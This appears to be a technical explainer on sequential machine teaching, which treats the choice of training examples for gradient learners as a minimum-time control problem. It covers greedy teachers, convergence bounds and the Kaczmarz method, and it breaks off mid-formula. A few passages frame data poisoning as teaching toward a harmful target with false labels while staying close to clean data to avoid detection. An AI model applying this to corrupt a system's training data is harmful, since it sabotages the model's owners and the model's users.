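# Sequential machine teaching of gradient-based learners as minimum-time control

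## The learner, the teacher and the minimum number of steps

Machine teaching is the inverse of ordinary machine learning. It starts with a target model and looks for training data that will lead a given learning algorithm to it. In sequential machine teaching, the learner takes examples one at a time and its model changes a little after each, as in gradient descent, the method behind most modern machine learning. The central question is how few examples the teacher needs to move the learner from its starting model to the target, if the teacher can choose each example based on the learner's current state.

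A teacher who knows the target model could often copy it directly to the learner, so the question of how to teach it arises only when the teacher can reach the learner solely through training examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives two such cases. A geologist who knows how to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic can pass that on to students only by choosing samples to show them. An attacker who wants a spam filter to let certain messages through cannot change its threshold directly, but can influence the filter by sending it mail if it keeps adapting to what it receives.

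The subject grew out of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data learning takes. In the 1990s, Goldman and Kearns asked in *On the Complexity of Teaching* how many examples a helpful teacher must reveal to single out one concept from a known class. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, extended the question to any learning algorithm whose workings the teacher knows, and listed data poisoning, the corruption of training data by an attacker, among the open problems. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied learners that update step by step. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, treated the search for the shortest training sequence as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system as quickly or with as little effort as possible. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching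 based Parameters*, continue work on the older question about sets of examples by matching concepts to small sets of labelled examples.

### One step of the learner

The learner is a model with parameters w, a list of numbers, together with a fixed rule for changing them. An example is a pair (x, y), where the input x is also a list of numbers and y is a label. If w_t is the model after t examples, the rule has the general form

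w_{t+1} = f(w_t, x_t, y_t).

For a gradient learner, f subtracts from w a small multiple of the gradient of the loss, the loss being a measure of how badly the model does on the example. The multiple is the step size η. Take a linear model, which predicts the label w·x (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)². The gradient is then (w·x − y)x, and the update, writing w' for the new model, is

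w' = w − η(w·x − y)x.

This is the least-squares learner, and it is about the simplest learner for which the question of the shortest sequence is already hard.

For example, let w = (0, 1) and η = 0.1, and let the teacher present x = (0.6, −0.8) with label y = 1. The prediction w·x is −0.8, so the error w·x − y is −1.8. The update adds 0.1 × 1.8 × x = (0.108, −0.144) to w, so the new model is (0.108, 0.856). If the target is (1, 0), the model's distance from it falls from 1.414 to 1.236. If the teacher presents the same example again, the error is −1.62, and the model moves by 0.162 instead of 0.18.

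Each update moves the model along the line of x, by a distance that depends on its current parameters w. The input x sets the direction of the step and also appears in the error, where it is multiplied by w, so doubling x may double the step, quadruple it, shrink it or reverse it. The model is linear, but its parameters respond nonlinearly to the data, which is why Lessard and colleagues warn readers not to take the problem for a trivial one.

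### Target, admissible examples and teaching time

The teacher is the person or program that chooses the examples. The target model, w*, is the set of parameters the teacher wants the learner to reach. The teacher may use only admissible examples, which in the least-squares problem are those with an input of norm at most R_x and a label between −R_y and R_y. The minimum teaching time T is the smallest number of admissible examples that takes the learner from its starting model w_0 to w*.

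Liu and colleagues call nearly the same quantity the iterative teaching dimension, though in their theorems the learner only has to come within a small distance ε of the target. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018), a paper on attacks, also considers an even looser goal, where the teacher accepts any model that classifies a single future input as the teacher wishes. Loosening the goal can lower T but never raise it, because every sequence that meets the strict goal also meets the loose one.

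The usual standard of comparison is a random teacher, which draws examples at random. That is simply ordinary stochastic gradient descent under another name.

This assumes that the teacher knows the starting model, the target, the update rule and its step size, and which examples are admissible. The learner applies its rule to each example without accounting for the fact that someone chose it. If there is also no noise, the teacher can compute every future state of the learner, so an open-loop sequence (a list of examples fixed in advance) can be as short as any produced by a feedback policy (a rule that picks each example based on the learner's current state). Observing the learner becomes useful when its actual state drifts from the teacher's predictions. According to Lessard and colleagues, accumulated small numerical errors are enough to cause this.

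### A set or a sequence

Goldman and Kearns studied a different learner, one that keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. Teaching succeeds when one hypothesis is left. The teaching dimension of a concept class is the smallest number of examples that is enough to teach any concept in the class when the teacher chooses the best examples for that concept. This is batch teaching, in which the learner gets all the examples at once and their order does not matter.

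Batch teaching can require very few examples. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that must find a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers at or above the threshold are positive and the rest negative. To locate it within 0.001, a learner fed random numbers needs on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that can choose which numbers to have labeled needs about 10, because it can keep halving the interval. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples at any precision, one just below the threshold and one just above. Two examples are also enough, in any number of dimensions, to teach a support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as it can from the examples on either side.

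Even in the batch setting, the right teaching set depends on the learner's algorithm if the learner does more than track which hypotheses fit the examples. Suppose the teacher wants to teach the line y = 2x. If the learner fits the slope by ordinary least squares, the single example x = 1, y = 2 is enough. Ridge regression adds a penalty that pulls the slope toward zero, and with a penalty weight of 1 the same example produces a slope of 1. The teacher can still use one example, but must change its label to 4 to offset the penalty.

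A gradient learner that starts at slope 0 with η = 0.1 moves to 0.2 after seeing that first example, x = 1 and y = 2, once. Each presentation of the example closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the learner needs 51 presentations to come within 0.01 of the target, and it never arrives exactly. The example still determines the right model, but the size of the smallest sufficient set doesn't measure how many steps the learner needs to reach it.

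The order of the examples starts to matter too. Take a learner at (0, 0) with η = 0.5 and two examples, the input (1, 0) with label 1 and the input (1, 1) with label 0. Presenting them in that order leaves the model at (0.25, −0.25), while the reverse order leaves it at (0.5, 0), because a learner at the origin already predicts 0 for the input (1, 1) and does not move. Liu and colleagues tested for this effect with three kinds of linear model on artificial data. They pooled all the examples their best-informed teacher had selected and trained a second learner on random draws from that pool. It converged more slowly than the learner that had received the examples in the teacher's order. Random draws also change how often each example recurs, so the experiment does not fully isolate order, but it does show that good teaching requires more than selecting good examples.

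The minimum teaching time is therefore a property of the learning algorithm and its settings more than of the type of model. The same logistic regression can have one teaching time under plain gradient descent and another under a more sophisticated optimiser. The step size alone also changes it. For moving the learner from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with inputs and labels limited to size 1, the shortest sequences that Lessard and colleagues computed had 3 examples at η = 0.4 and 1,499 at η = 0.001.

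### Why the limits on examples make the problem

Without a limit on labels, the least-squares problem has an uninteresting answer. Let the teacher choose any positive number a and present

x = a(w* − w), y = w·x + 1/(ηa).

The error w·x − y is then −1/(ηa), so the update gives w' = w + η × 1/(ηa) × a(w* − w) = w*. The learner reaches the target in one step from any starting point.

Limiting only the length of the input does not stop the teacher from reaching the target in one step. With η = 0.01, a learner at (0, 1) and a target at (1, 0), an input of length 1 needs a label of about 141. If the input can be only a hundredth as long, the label rises to about 14,142 and the learner still reaches the target. The truthful label for the first input, which is the one the target model would give, is about 0.7. The teacher makes the label wrong by exactly the amount needed for a single update to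 move the learner all the way to the target.

With both limits in place, no step can be longer than η(‖w‖R_x + R_y)R_x, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. With η = 0.01 and both limits equal to 1, a step from (0, 1) can be at most 0.02 long, and the target is 1.41 away. For this task, Lessard and colleagues found a sequence of 151 examples.

If the teacher must label truthfully, then y = w*·x and the update becomes w' = w + η((w* − w)·x)x. The teacher does best to point x along the gap w* − w, and each step then closes a fraction η‖x‖² of it. One step suffices if the input may be as long as 1/√η, which is 10 when η = 0.01. If inputs may be no longer than 1, each step at that η closes at most 1% of the gap, so the learner never reaches the target exactly. Coming within 0.01 of it from (0, 1) takes at least 493 examples, whereas a teacher who may choose any label between −1 and 1 can reach it exactly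 in 151. A minimum teaching time can therefore exist for arrival within ε but not for exact arrival.

Liu and colleagues limit the inputs and, for regression, leave the labels free, so their rules, read literally, allow the one-step trick against squared loss. Their proof for squared loss uses truthful labels instead, and the limit on inputs makes the teaching take many steps. They note that a teacher could in principle finish in one iteration, but that limits on the available examples usually prevent it. Under absolute loss, |w·x − y|, the gradient has the same size whether the error is large or small, so an extreme label does not make the step larger, and one example is enough only when the input may be at least as long as the distance to the target divided by η.

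A minimum teaching time is close to meaningless unless it is stated with the step size, the input limit, the label limit and the rule on truthfulness.

### Teaching as steering

Minimum-time control is an old engineering problem in which the task is to find the sequence of inputs that takes a system from its current state to a target state in the least time. For example, a driver may want to stop a car at a mark down the road as soon as possible, using an engine and brakes of limited power. The car's position and speed are its state, the pedals are the input, and mechanics determines how the input changes the state. If power were unlimited, the driver could make the time as close to zero as they liked, and the problem would be trivial. It is similarly trivial for a teacher with unbounded labels.

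The vocabulary of control carries over term by term.

| Control theory | Sequential teaching |
|---|---|
| Plant, the system under control | The learner |
| State | The current parameters w |
| Input | The next example (x, y) |
| Constraint set | The admissible examples |
| Terminal time | The number of examples, T |

In control theory, the goal is to find the plan with the lowest total cost, which is the sum of a running cost for each step and a terminal cost for the final state. Zhu sets the running cost to 1 per example and the terminal cost to infinity for any final state other than w*. The total cost of a sequence that reaches w* is then its length, so minimizing the cost gives the shortest teaching sequence. Batch teaching is a degenerate case with a single step, in which the input is an entire training set. Since the number of steps is always one, the cost has to depend on something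 else, such as the size of the set.

Treating teaching as a minimum-time control problem makes sixty years of theory and software available, including Pontryagin's conditions, which every time-optimal path must satisfy. This doesn't solve the problem by itself, and no formula for the shortest sequence is available for the least-squares learner with limits on x and y. The control view also gives a reason to distrust the obvious greedy strategy of choosing whichever example brings the learner closest to the target after one step. To move the learner from (0, 1) to (1, 0), the greedy strategy took 219 examples, while the control solution took 151. Lessard and colleagues remark that their optimal sequences look circuitous.

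The table does not record whether w* is a good model. The target is a list of numbers, and the update rule, the admissible examples and T are the same whether those numbers describe an accurate spam filter or a sabotaged one. A data poisoner is in this sense a teacher with a harmful target, and the overview by Zhu and colleagues treats the teacher's intention as one of several dimensions along which teaching problems vary. False labels do not distinguish a poisoner from other teachers either. The teacher of the ridge learner above gave a false label to convey the correct line, and a poisoner can give every input the label that its harmful target would give.

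An educator usually wants only a short lesson, while a poisoner also wants to avoid detection. In Zhu's control formulation of poisoning, the running cost typically measures how far the attacker's examples depart from a clean reference sequence. A running cost of 1 per example is the special case in which the attacker cares only about speed. A poisoner who has to stay close to the clean data will in general choose different examples and may need more than T of them.

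## Choosing the best next example

The greedy strategy chooses one example at a time instead of searching through whole sequences. Liu and colleagues worked out its rule for what they called an omniscient teacher, who knows the learner's parameters, loss and step size.

### A score for every example

Let g be the gradient of the loss on an example (x, y) at the learner's current parameters w, so that the update is w' = w − ηg. Multiplying out the squared distance to the target after the update gives

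‖w' − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η(w − w*)·g.

The first term on the right is the same for every example, so the teacher only has to compare the other two. The greedy rule is to present the example with the lowest score, where the score is

η²‖g‖² − 2η(w − w*)·g.

A negative score means the step brings the learner closer to the target. The score can't fall below −‖w − w*‖², and it equals that value when the learner lands exactly on the target.

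Liu and colleagues call (w − w*)·g the usefulness of the example. It is large when the gradient points from the target toward the learner, because the learner moves against the gradient and so steps toward the target. They call ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient, the difficulty. It counts against an example because a long step can overshoot or go sideways. The name comes from its value when inputs have length 1, which is the squared error in linear regression, the squared probability that the learner gives to the wrong label in logistic regression, and, for a support vector machine, 1 if the example lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary and 0 otherwise. Difficulty depends only on the current learner, while usefulness also depends on the target.

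The least-squares learner is again at (0, 1), with target (1, 0), η = 0.1, input (0.6, −0.8) and label 1. The gradient is (−1.08, 1.44), the difficulty is 3.24 and the usefulness is 2.52. The score is 0.0324 − 0.504 = −0.4716, so the squared distance to the target falls from 2 to 1.5284, and the distance itself becomes about 1.236.

If inputs and labels can be at most 1 in magnitude, this example is almost the best available. The greedy choice is the input (0.52, −0.85), approximately, with label 1, which leaves the learner 1.235 from the target. An input aimed straight at the target, (0.71, −0.71), leaves it at 1.244. The greedy input is about 14 degrees off the direct line because this tilt increases the learner's error and lengthens the step. In Lessard and colleagues' experiments, the greedy path also did not necessarily head for w*.

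As a procedure, greedy teaching runs as follows.

1. Start with the learner at w_0.
2. For each admissible example, compute the gradient at the learner's current parameters and the score.
3. Present the example with the lowest score.
4. Let the learner apply its update.
5. Stop if the learner is within ε of w* or the budget of steps has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

### Easy examples first

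The teacher weights difficulty by η² and usefulness by 2η, so the trade-off between them depends on the step size. Suppose the learner is at distance 1 from the target and the teacher can choose between two examples. The easy one has a gradient of length 1 that lines up perfectly with the gap, so its difficulty and usefulness are both 1. The hard one has a gradient of length 2 that lines up less well, with difficulty 4 and usefulness 1.2. At η = 0.5, the easy example leaves the learner at distance 0.5 and the hard one leaves it at 0.89. At η = 0.1, the hard example is slightly better, leaving the learner at 0.894 compared with 0.9 for the easy one. The hard example is better when η is below about 0.13.

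When the step size starts large and shrinks during training, as it does in many schedules, the greedy teacher tends to choose easy examples early and hard ones late. This resembles curriculum learning, which deliberately orders examples from easy to hard.

Liu and colleagues argue that the same drift should appear at a fixed step size, because gradients are usually large at the start, when difficulty matters more, and small near the target. This argument is weaker, because usefulness depends on both the gradient and the gap to the target, so it shrinks too. For the least-squares learner with truthful labels and inputs of length 1, difficulty and usefulness both equal ((w − w*)·x)². The score is then −η(2 − η) times that number, so for any step size below 2 the greedy teacher picks the example with the largest error at every step.

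*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) uses a rule close to this special case to teach much larger models. The learner is a neural network built on attention, which relates the parts of a sequence to each other. In each round, the teacher presents the sequences on which the learner's outputs differ most from the target's.

With logistic loss, choosing examples by usefulness alone can produce a drift from easy to hard. If labels are 1 or −1, an example's usefulness is the learner's probability of getting it wrong, multiplied by y(w* − w)·x. A learner that starts at zero has a one-half probability of error on every example, so the most useful examples are those that the target model classifies most confidently. Once the learner also classifies them confidently, it is less likely to get them wrong, so they become less useful and examples nearer the boundary take their place.

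A teacher who is free to set labels can adjust the difficulty of an example directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, let the teacher draw inputs at random and choose only the labels. For least squares, the greedy label has a formula:

y = (1 − λ)(w·x) + λ(w*·x), with λ = 1/(η‖x‖²).

The label is a mixture of the learner's own prediction and the target's label, with weight λ on the target's label. It moves the learner to the point closest to w* on the line through w in the direction of x. As η falls, λ rises and the mixture shifts toward the target's label, which the 2021 paper presents as support for teaching from easy to hard. But for inputs of length 1, the mixture lies between the learner's prediction and the target's label only if η is at least 1. At η = 0.01, λ is 100 and the mixture lies far beyond the target's label. If x also points from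 w straight toward w*, the formula gives the exaggerated label that lets a teacher with no label limit finish in one step.

### Where the examples come from

The rule selects the best admissible example, so its results depend on which examples are admissible. Liu and colleagues distinguish four ways of supplying examples. The table shows each one with an input limit of R = 1. Where a pool is used, it contains only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

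| Supply | What the teacher may present | Inputs available in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Any input of length at most R | Every point within distance 1 of the origin |
| Combination | Any weighted sum of pool inputs, up to length R | Every point within distance 1 of the origin |
| Rescalable pool | Any pool input, lengthened, shortened or flipped, up to length R | Points on the two axes, up to length 1 |
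| Fixed pool | The pool inputs as they are | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

Synthesis gives the teacher the most freedom, and the proofs of exponential speedup start from it. Combination is just as strong if the gap between the learner's start and the target lies in the span of the pool, meaning that some weighted sum of pool inputs equals it. Every update moves the learner along an input, so its total change always lies in the span of the inputs it has seen. If part of the gap lies outside the pool's span, no teacher limited to that pool can close it. In machine learning, the teacher usually has a fixed pool and can choose only which item comes next.

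Liu and colleagues compared the four ways of supplying examples on linear regression, with a pool of 30 random points. Combination did exactly as well as synthesis in two dimensions but much worse in 70, as expected, since 30 inputs can span at most 30 dimensions. Synthesis usually did best, and the rescalable pool beat the fixed one.

### The cost of choosing

With a fixed pool, the greedy teacher scores every example before each step. For a pool of 2,000 examples, that is 2,000 scores for each example the learner sees. The minimum teaching time counts only the examples presented, so it excludes this work, but in practice the scoring can take more computation than the saved steps would have.

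*Locality Sensitive Teaching* (2021) uses hashing to avoid scanning every example each time it picks one. Before teaching begins, the method sorts the examples into tables so that similar ones land in the same bucket. At each step it forms a query from the current learner and the target, and one or two lookups return an example that probably has a good score. Xu, Chen and colleagues report that teaching ran up to 425 times faster than with the full scan on small devices, used up to 99.76% less energy, and worked as well or better.

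When the teacher synthesizes examples instead of choosing them from a pool, it must solve an optimization problem at each step. For the least-squares learner with limits on inputs and labels, this problem is not convex, so a numerical solver may return an example that is only locally optimal. Lessard and colleagues solved the problem at every step with a general-purpose routine.

Greedily choosing one example at a time takes far less computation than searching for the best whole sequence. A teacher with a pool of n examples and T steps has n^T possible sequences, because examples can repeat. With 2,000 examples and ten steps, that is about 10³³ sequences, whereas the greedy teacher computes 20,000 scores.

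### When greedy is never slower than random

A greedy choice is the best possible for one step but may not be the best over many. Greedy steps could, in principle, lead the learner to a point from which further progress is slow, while a random teacher happens to find a better route. Liu and colleagues found a condition, which they call teaching monotonicity, that rules this out.

The best next distance of a model w is the smallest distance to the target w* that the learner can reach from w with one admissible example. If a model closer to the target never has a larger best next distance than one farther away, then a greedy teacher's learner is at least as close to the target after every step as a random teacher's learner, given the same starting model and step size.

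The proof is by induction. Both learners start at w_0 and the greedy teacher chooses the best first step, so after one example its learner is at least as close to the target as the randomly taught learner. Suppose this holds after k examples. By the condition, the smallest distance the greedily taught learner can reach with one more example is no larger than the smallest the randomly taught learner can reach. The greedy teacher chooses an example that reaches its smallest distance, and the random teacher cannot do better than its own, so the greedily taught learner is also at least as close after k + 1 examples.

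Liu and colleagues state that squared loss meets the condition when the teacher may use any input up to length R. The formulas in their printed proof contain slips, but the claim is easy to check for truthful labels. The best step then reduces the distance to the target by a fixed fraction ηR², or to zero if ηR² is at least 1. The distance after the best step therefore shrinks with the distance before it.

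The condition is much stricter than it looks. If two models are equally far from the target, applying the condition to them in both orders shows that they must still be equally far from it after each receives its best next example. The most progress a learner can make in one step must therefore depend only on its current distance from the target.

A fixed pool usually breaks this requirement. Suppose the pool contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), with truthful labels and η = 0.1. If the gap to the target is (1, 0), the best example shortens it from 1 to 0.9, but a diagonal gap of the same length shrinks only to about 0.95.

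The condition also fails when labels are limited, even if every input up to length 1 is available. With labels between −1 and 1, η = 0.1 and the target at (1, 0), learners at (2.414, 0) and (−0.414, 0) are equally far from the target. The first can get to within 1.07 of it in one step and the second only to within 1.27, because a model with larger parameters can make larger errors and so take longer steps. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the bounded least-squares problem of Lessard and colleagues, and it doesn't cover most pools of real data either. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a greedy teacher may still beat a random one in these cases, but evidence for that has to come from experiments.

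Liu and colleagues prove a weaker version in their 2021 paper on labels. Both teachers draw inputs at random, and under a similar condition the teacher who chooses labels greedily is, on average, no slower than the random teacher.

None of these results shows that the greedy sequence is the shortest. They compare it only with random examples, and the control solution of Lessard and colleagues was shorter. Xu and colleagues trained a logistic learner for five steps on four data points and tried all 1,024 possible sequences. The sequence with the lowest training loss presented point A five times, while the greedy teacher presented point C five times. The greedy rule minimizes distance to w*, not training loss, so the different measures may explain part of the difference. A teacher that sampled among the high-scoring examples, instead of always taking the top one, also reached a lower loss than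 the greedy teacher.

### The 2017 experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the greedy teacher mostly on fixed pools, where their theorem guarantees little. Every teacher in a comparison used the same step size and, on the artificial data, the same random initial model. They measured training loss, distance to w* and test accuracy. They also ran two teachers with less knowledge, one that sees only the learner's outputs and one that trains its own imitation of the learner.

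The first experiments used artificial data and three linear models: ridge regression, logistic regression and a support vector machine. The data for the two classifiers consisted of 1,000 points per class in ten dimensions, drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clouds centered at 0.5 and −0.5 in every coordinate. The step size was 0.0001. In all three models, the greedy teacher brought the learner to the target faster than random examples did.

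At a step size of 0.0001, the difficulty term has so little weight that the teacher in effect ranked examples by usefulness alone until the learner was very close to the target. Because the clouds overlap, about 6% of the points fall on the wrong side of even the best boundary. A random teacher presents these points as often as any others, while a greedy teacher can skip the ones that would push the learner away from the target, so some of the speedup may come from filtering out misleading examples.

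In the control described earlier, random draws from the teacher's selected examples taught the learner more slowly than the teacher's own sequence. Liu and colleagues also report an experiment with points spread evenly around a circle and split into two classes, in which random draws from the selected examples beat random draws from the whole pool. So part of the gain comes from which examples the teacher selects, and the rest from their order and how often each one recurs. Separating order from repetition would have required a control that shuffled the teacher's exact sequence, repeats included.

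The second set of experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Liu and colleagues reduced each image from 784 pixels to 24 numbers with a random projection, and taught a logistic learner to tell 0 from 1 or 3 from 5 with a step size of 0.001. The greedy teacher was again the fastest. The digits it selected were easy to recognize at first and harder later, which fits the account of logistic loss above.

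The third set of experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. Liu and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers to 83.5% accuracy, then used the greedy teacher to teach only its last layer, a 32-by-10 table of weights. The target was the last layer that ordinary training had produced. The greedy teacher reduced the training loss much faster than random examples did, and some of the taught layers scored better on test images than the target. An exact copy of the target would have scored the same as the target, so the higher scores aren't evidence that the learner reached it. Teaching one layer on top of fixed features is still a linear problem, so it is unclear how the rule would work if every layer were changing.

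Liu and colleagues present nearly all of these results as curves. The experiments support the claim that greedy selection was faster on these tasks, but the paper doesn't state how many steps it saved, so there is no speedup factor to compare with theory.

The last experiment used video from cameras worn by four one-year-olds at play. A logistic learner had to identify ten toys in just under 4,000 frames, more than half of which showed the same toy frog. The greedy teacher chose long runs of similar views of one object before moving on to another. Liu and colleagues compared these sequences by eye with the infants' own experience and reported the same pattern.

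A simpler explanation is the small step size, 0.001. A step that small hardly changes the learner, so the example that scored best before it, or a similar one, usually scores best again. In an extreme case, Xu and colleagues taught a model to recognize COVID-19 in lung scans, and the greedy teacher's first twelve examples were just two images, repeated.

Yang and Baba (2020), in *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers*, tested the greedy rule on simulated students, showing each student an example at most once. The students were logistic learners with a step size of 0.01. One task was to tell apart two kinds of insect in 2,000 generated images, each described by two features. On this task, the greedy teacher did not improve the quarter of students who started with the highest ability. The target model itself scored only 0.762 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these students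 had little to gain from getting closer to it.

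## When chosen examples beat random data, and by how much

In their 2017 paper, Liu and colleagues also proved that each chosen example shrinks the learner's distance from the target by at least a fixed percentage if the teacher can construct any input of length up to R and the loss meets a condition that most common losses satisfy. They describe this as an exponential improvement over random data, which is right when the random data has noisy labels. But if the labels are noiseless and the learner minimizes squared loss, random data also shrinks the distance by a fixed percentage on average. The teacher then reduces the number of examples needed by a constant factor, although it can be a large one.

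### The exponential theorem

Let e = w − w* be the gap between the learner and the target. For a model that predicts w·x, the gradient of the loss on an example is βx, where β is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. For squared loss, β is the prediction error w·x − y. Suppose the teacher presents an input that lies along the gap, x = γe for some number γ. The update then gives

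w' − w* = e − ηβγe = (1 − ηγβ)e.

The learner stays on the straight line to the target, and its distance from the target changes by a factor of 1 − ηγβ. If γβ is between 0 and 1/η, this factor is between 0 and 1, so the learner moves toward the target without overshooting.

The theorem assumes that for every model w there is a γ with |γ| ≤ R/‖e‖, and an admissible label, for which 0 < γβ ≤ 1/η. Let ν be the smallest value that γβ takes along the way. The greedy teacher then brings the learner within ε of the target after at most

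log(‖w_0 − w*‖/ε) / log(1/(1 − ην))

examples, rounded up.

From any model w, the teacher can present the example above, which multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ην. The greedy teacher picks whichever example gives the smallest next distance, so it does at least as well. After t examples, the distance is therefore at most (1 − ην)^t times its initial value, and solving for t gives the formula.

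The bound holds from whatever model the greedy teacher has reached, so this argument does not require teaching monotonicity. It does require ν > 0. The printed condition only makes γβ positive at each model, so γβ could still approach zero and stall the learner. The proof for each loss therefore has to show that γβ has a positive minimum.

"Exponential" here describes how accuracy grows with the number of examples. Since ε appears only inside a logarithm, each extra factor of 10 in accuracy takes the same number of examples, about 229 for truthful labels, inputs of length 1 and η = 0.01. Optimization textbooks call this linear convergence. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) calls a loss exponentially teachable if the number of examples, including any test questions the teacher asks the learner, grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε).

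The theorem also assumes a fixed step size. If the step size after t examples is instead 0.5/t, and the teacher presents truthful inputs of length 1 aimed straight at the target, the distance falls only in proportion to 1/√t. Cutting it to 1% of its starting value takes about 3,180 examples, and cutting it to 0.1% takes about 318,000. Liu and colleagues note that a teacher facing a changing step size needs a larger R. Here, the inputs would have to grow in proportion to √t to keep the exponential rate.

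### Which losses qualify

For squared loss with truthful labels, β = e·x = γ‖e‖², so γβ = ‖x‖². Each example closes a fraction η‖x‖² of the gap, as in the first section, and any input no longer than 1/√η meets the condition.

The same calculation covers any loss whose derivative β is zero at the truthful prediction and grows at a rate between two positive constants, ζ and L, as the prediction moves away from it. Then γβ lies between ζ‖x‖² and L‖x‖². Liu and colleagues state this result for losses that are strongly convex in w, meaning that they curve upward in every direction. But the loss on a single example does not change when w moves at right angles to x, so this condition, taken literally, excludes every model with more than one parameter. The loss has to be strongly convex in the prediction instead.

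For absolute loss, β is 1 or −1, so γβ is γ if the teacher gives γ the right sign. The proof fixes γ at the smaller of 1/η and R/‖w_0 − w*‖, so the inputs get shorter as the learner approaches the target. For the move from (0, 1) to (1, 0) with η = 0.01 and R = 1, cutting the distance to 1% of its initial value this way takes 649 examples. If the teacher instead keeps using inputs of length 1, each one moves the learner by 0.01, and a shorter 142nd input reaches the target exactly. The theorem's count is therefore a loose upper bound here.

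Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) with labels 1 and −1. Its gradient is zero once y(w·x) reaches 1, so the teacher needs an example on the line to the target that the learner does not already classify this confidently. With label −1 and a positive γ, this means

1 + γ(w·e) > 0.

The product w·e = ‖w‖² − w·w* is smallest halfway between the origin and the target, where it equals −‖w*‖²/4. The condition therefore holds everywhere if γ‖w*‖² is less than 4, and the gap then shrinks by the factor 1 − ηγ.

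The printed proof drops γ from this inequality and concludes that hinge loss is exponentially teachable if the target has length at most 1. With γ restored, that condition is not enough if the teacher picks too large a γ, and a teacher who makes γ small enough can handle a target of any length. For example, a learner at (2, 0) with target (3, 0) does not move when it sees the input (1, 0) with label 1, because its score is already 2. The input (0.4, 0) gets a score of 0.8 and still moves the learner.

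The derivative of logistic loss never reaches zero, but it becomes tiny when the learner is confident. The same bound on w·e gives

γβ ≥ γ/(1 + exp(γ‖w*‖²/4)).

Liu and colleagues again assume a target of length at most 1, so a single constant works for all such targets. A longer target is still exponentially teachable, but γ must shrink in proportion to 1/‖w*‖². For both classification losses, the number of examples therefore grows roughly with the square of the target's length.

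### Random data with truthful labels

A system of linear equations is a set of truthful examples for a least-squares learner. Each equation a·w = b is an example with input a and label b, and the solution of the system is the target. Stefan Kaczmarz, a Polish mathematician, proposed in 1937 to solve such systems by starting with a guess and repeatedly moving it to the nearest point that satisfies one of the equations. The move is

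w' = w − (w·a − b)a/‖a‖²,

which is one update of the least-squares learner with step size 1/‖a‖². A form of this method ran in the first medical scanner, according to Strohmer and Vershynin, in *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence*. They proved how fast it converges when the equations come in random order.

Their proof starts from the geometry of one step. The move is at right angles to the gap that remains after it, so by Pythagoras' theorem

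‖e'‖² = ‖e‖² − (e·a)²/‖a‖² = ‖e‖²(1 − cos²θ),

where θ is the angle between the gap and the input. A random equation therefore removes, on average, a share of the squared distance equal to the average of cos²θ. Strohmer and Vershynin drew each equation with probability proportional to ‖a‖² and showed that this average is at least 1/κ², whatever the gap. Here κ is the scaled condition number, which measures how unevenly the inputs cover the possible directions. It follows that the average squared distance after k random examples is at most (1 − 1/κ²)^k times its starting value.

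Random data is thus exponential too, in the same sense as the teacher's examples. What differs is the rate. For inputs of length 1 and a step size η below 1, the squared distance after one example is

‖e'‖² = ‖e‖²(1 − η(2 − η)cos²θ).

The teacher aims each input along the gap, which makes cos²θ equal to 1. With random inputs, cos²θ averages 1/κ² when the gap lies in the worst direction. When η is small, the teacher therefore needs about 1/κ² as many examples as random sampling does. If the inputs cover all directions equally, κ² equals the dimension d, and otherwise it is larger.

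A rare direction can make κ² much larger than d. Strohmer and Vershynin describe a system in which every input lies along one of a set of perpendicular axes, and one axis appears in only a fraction 1/κ² of the equations. If that fraction is one in 1,000 and the learner's whole gap lies along the rare axis, a random teacher needs 1,000 examples on average to draw one that moves the learner, while a teacher who chooses examples needs only one. This difference can occur even when the model has only two parameters.

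Their bound on the random rate is close to tight. They showed that every system has a starting point from which the average squared distance after k examples is at least 1 − 2k/κ² of its initial value, so halving it takes at least κ²/4 examples. *Randomized Kaczmarz solver for noisy linear systems* (2009) adds that some systems meet the upper bound exactly, and *A Weighted Randomized Kaczmarz Method for Solving Linear Systems* (2020) reports that the rate describes typical behavior as well as the worst case.

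A better sampling distribution can't remove the factor of d if the draws ignore the learner's current state. The squared cosines between any one input and d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so in at least one direction the average squared cosine over the draws is at most 1/d. A random teacher can reduce the part of the factor that comes from inputs of unequal length by drawing long ones more often. To get the factor below d in every direction, the teacher has to use the learner's current state or plan the sequence in advance.

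In their 2021 paper on labels, Liu and colleagues claim that a random teacher cannot achieve exponential teachability and needs on the order of 1/ε examples. The claim appears next to a theorem that assumes interpolation, meaning that the target minimizes the loss on every example. For the least-squares learner, interpolation is the same as truthful labels, and the claim is false in that case. It is closer to the truth for absolute loss, whose gradient does not shrink near the target. With a fixed step size η and random inputs of length 1, every update has length η, so the learner keeps jittering around the target at a distance of a few multiples of η. The teacher's advantage then has no upper limit, because the random learner never reaches a fine enough accuracy.

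### Noisy labels

When the labels contain noise, random data loses its exponential rate for squared loss as well. Needell, Srebro and Ward (2013), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm*, analyzed random examples for smooth losses whose average is strongly convex. They measure noise by σ², the average squared length of the gradient at the target. It is zero only if the target fits every example perfectly. With a well-chosen step size, the average squared distance falls to ε² or below after

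2 log(2‖w_0 − w*‖²/ε²) × (L/μ + σ²/(μ²ε²))

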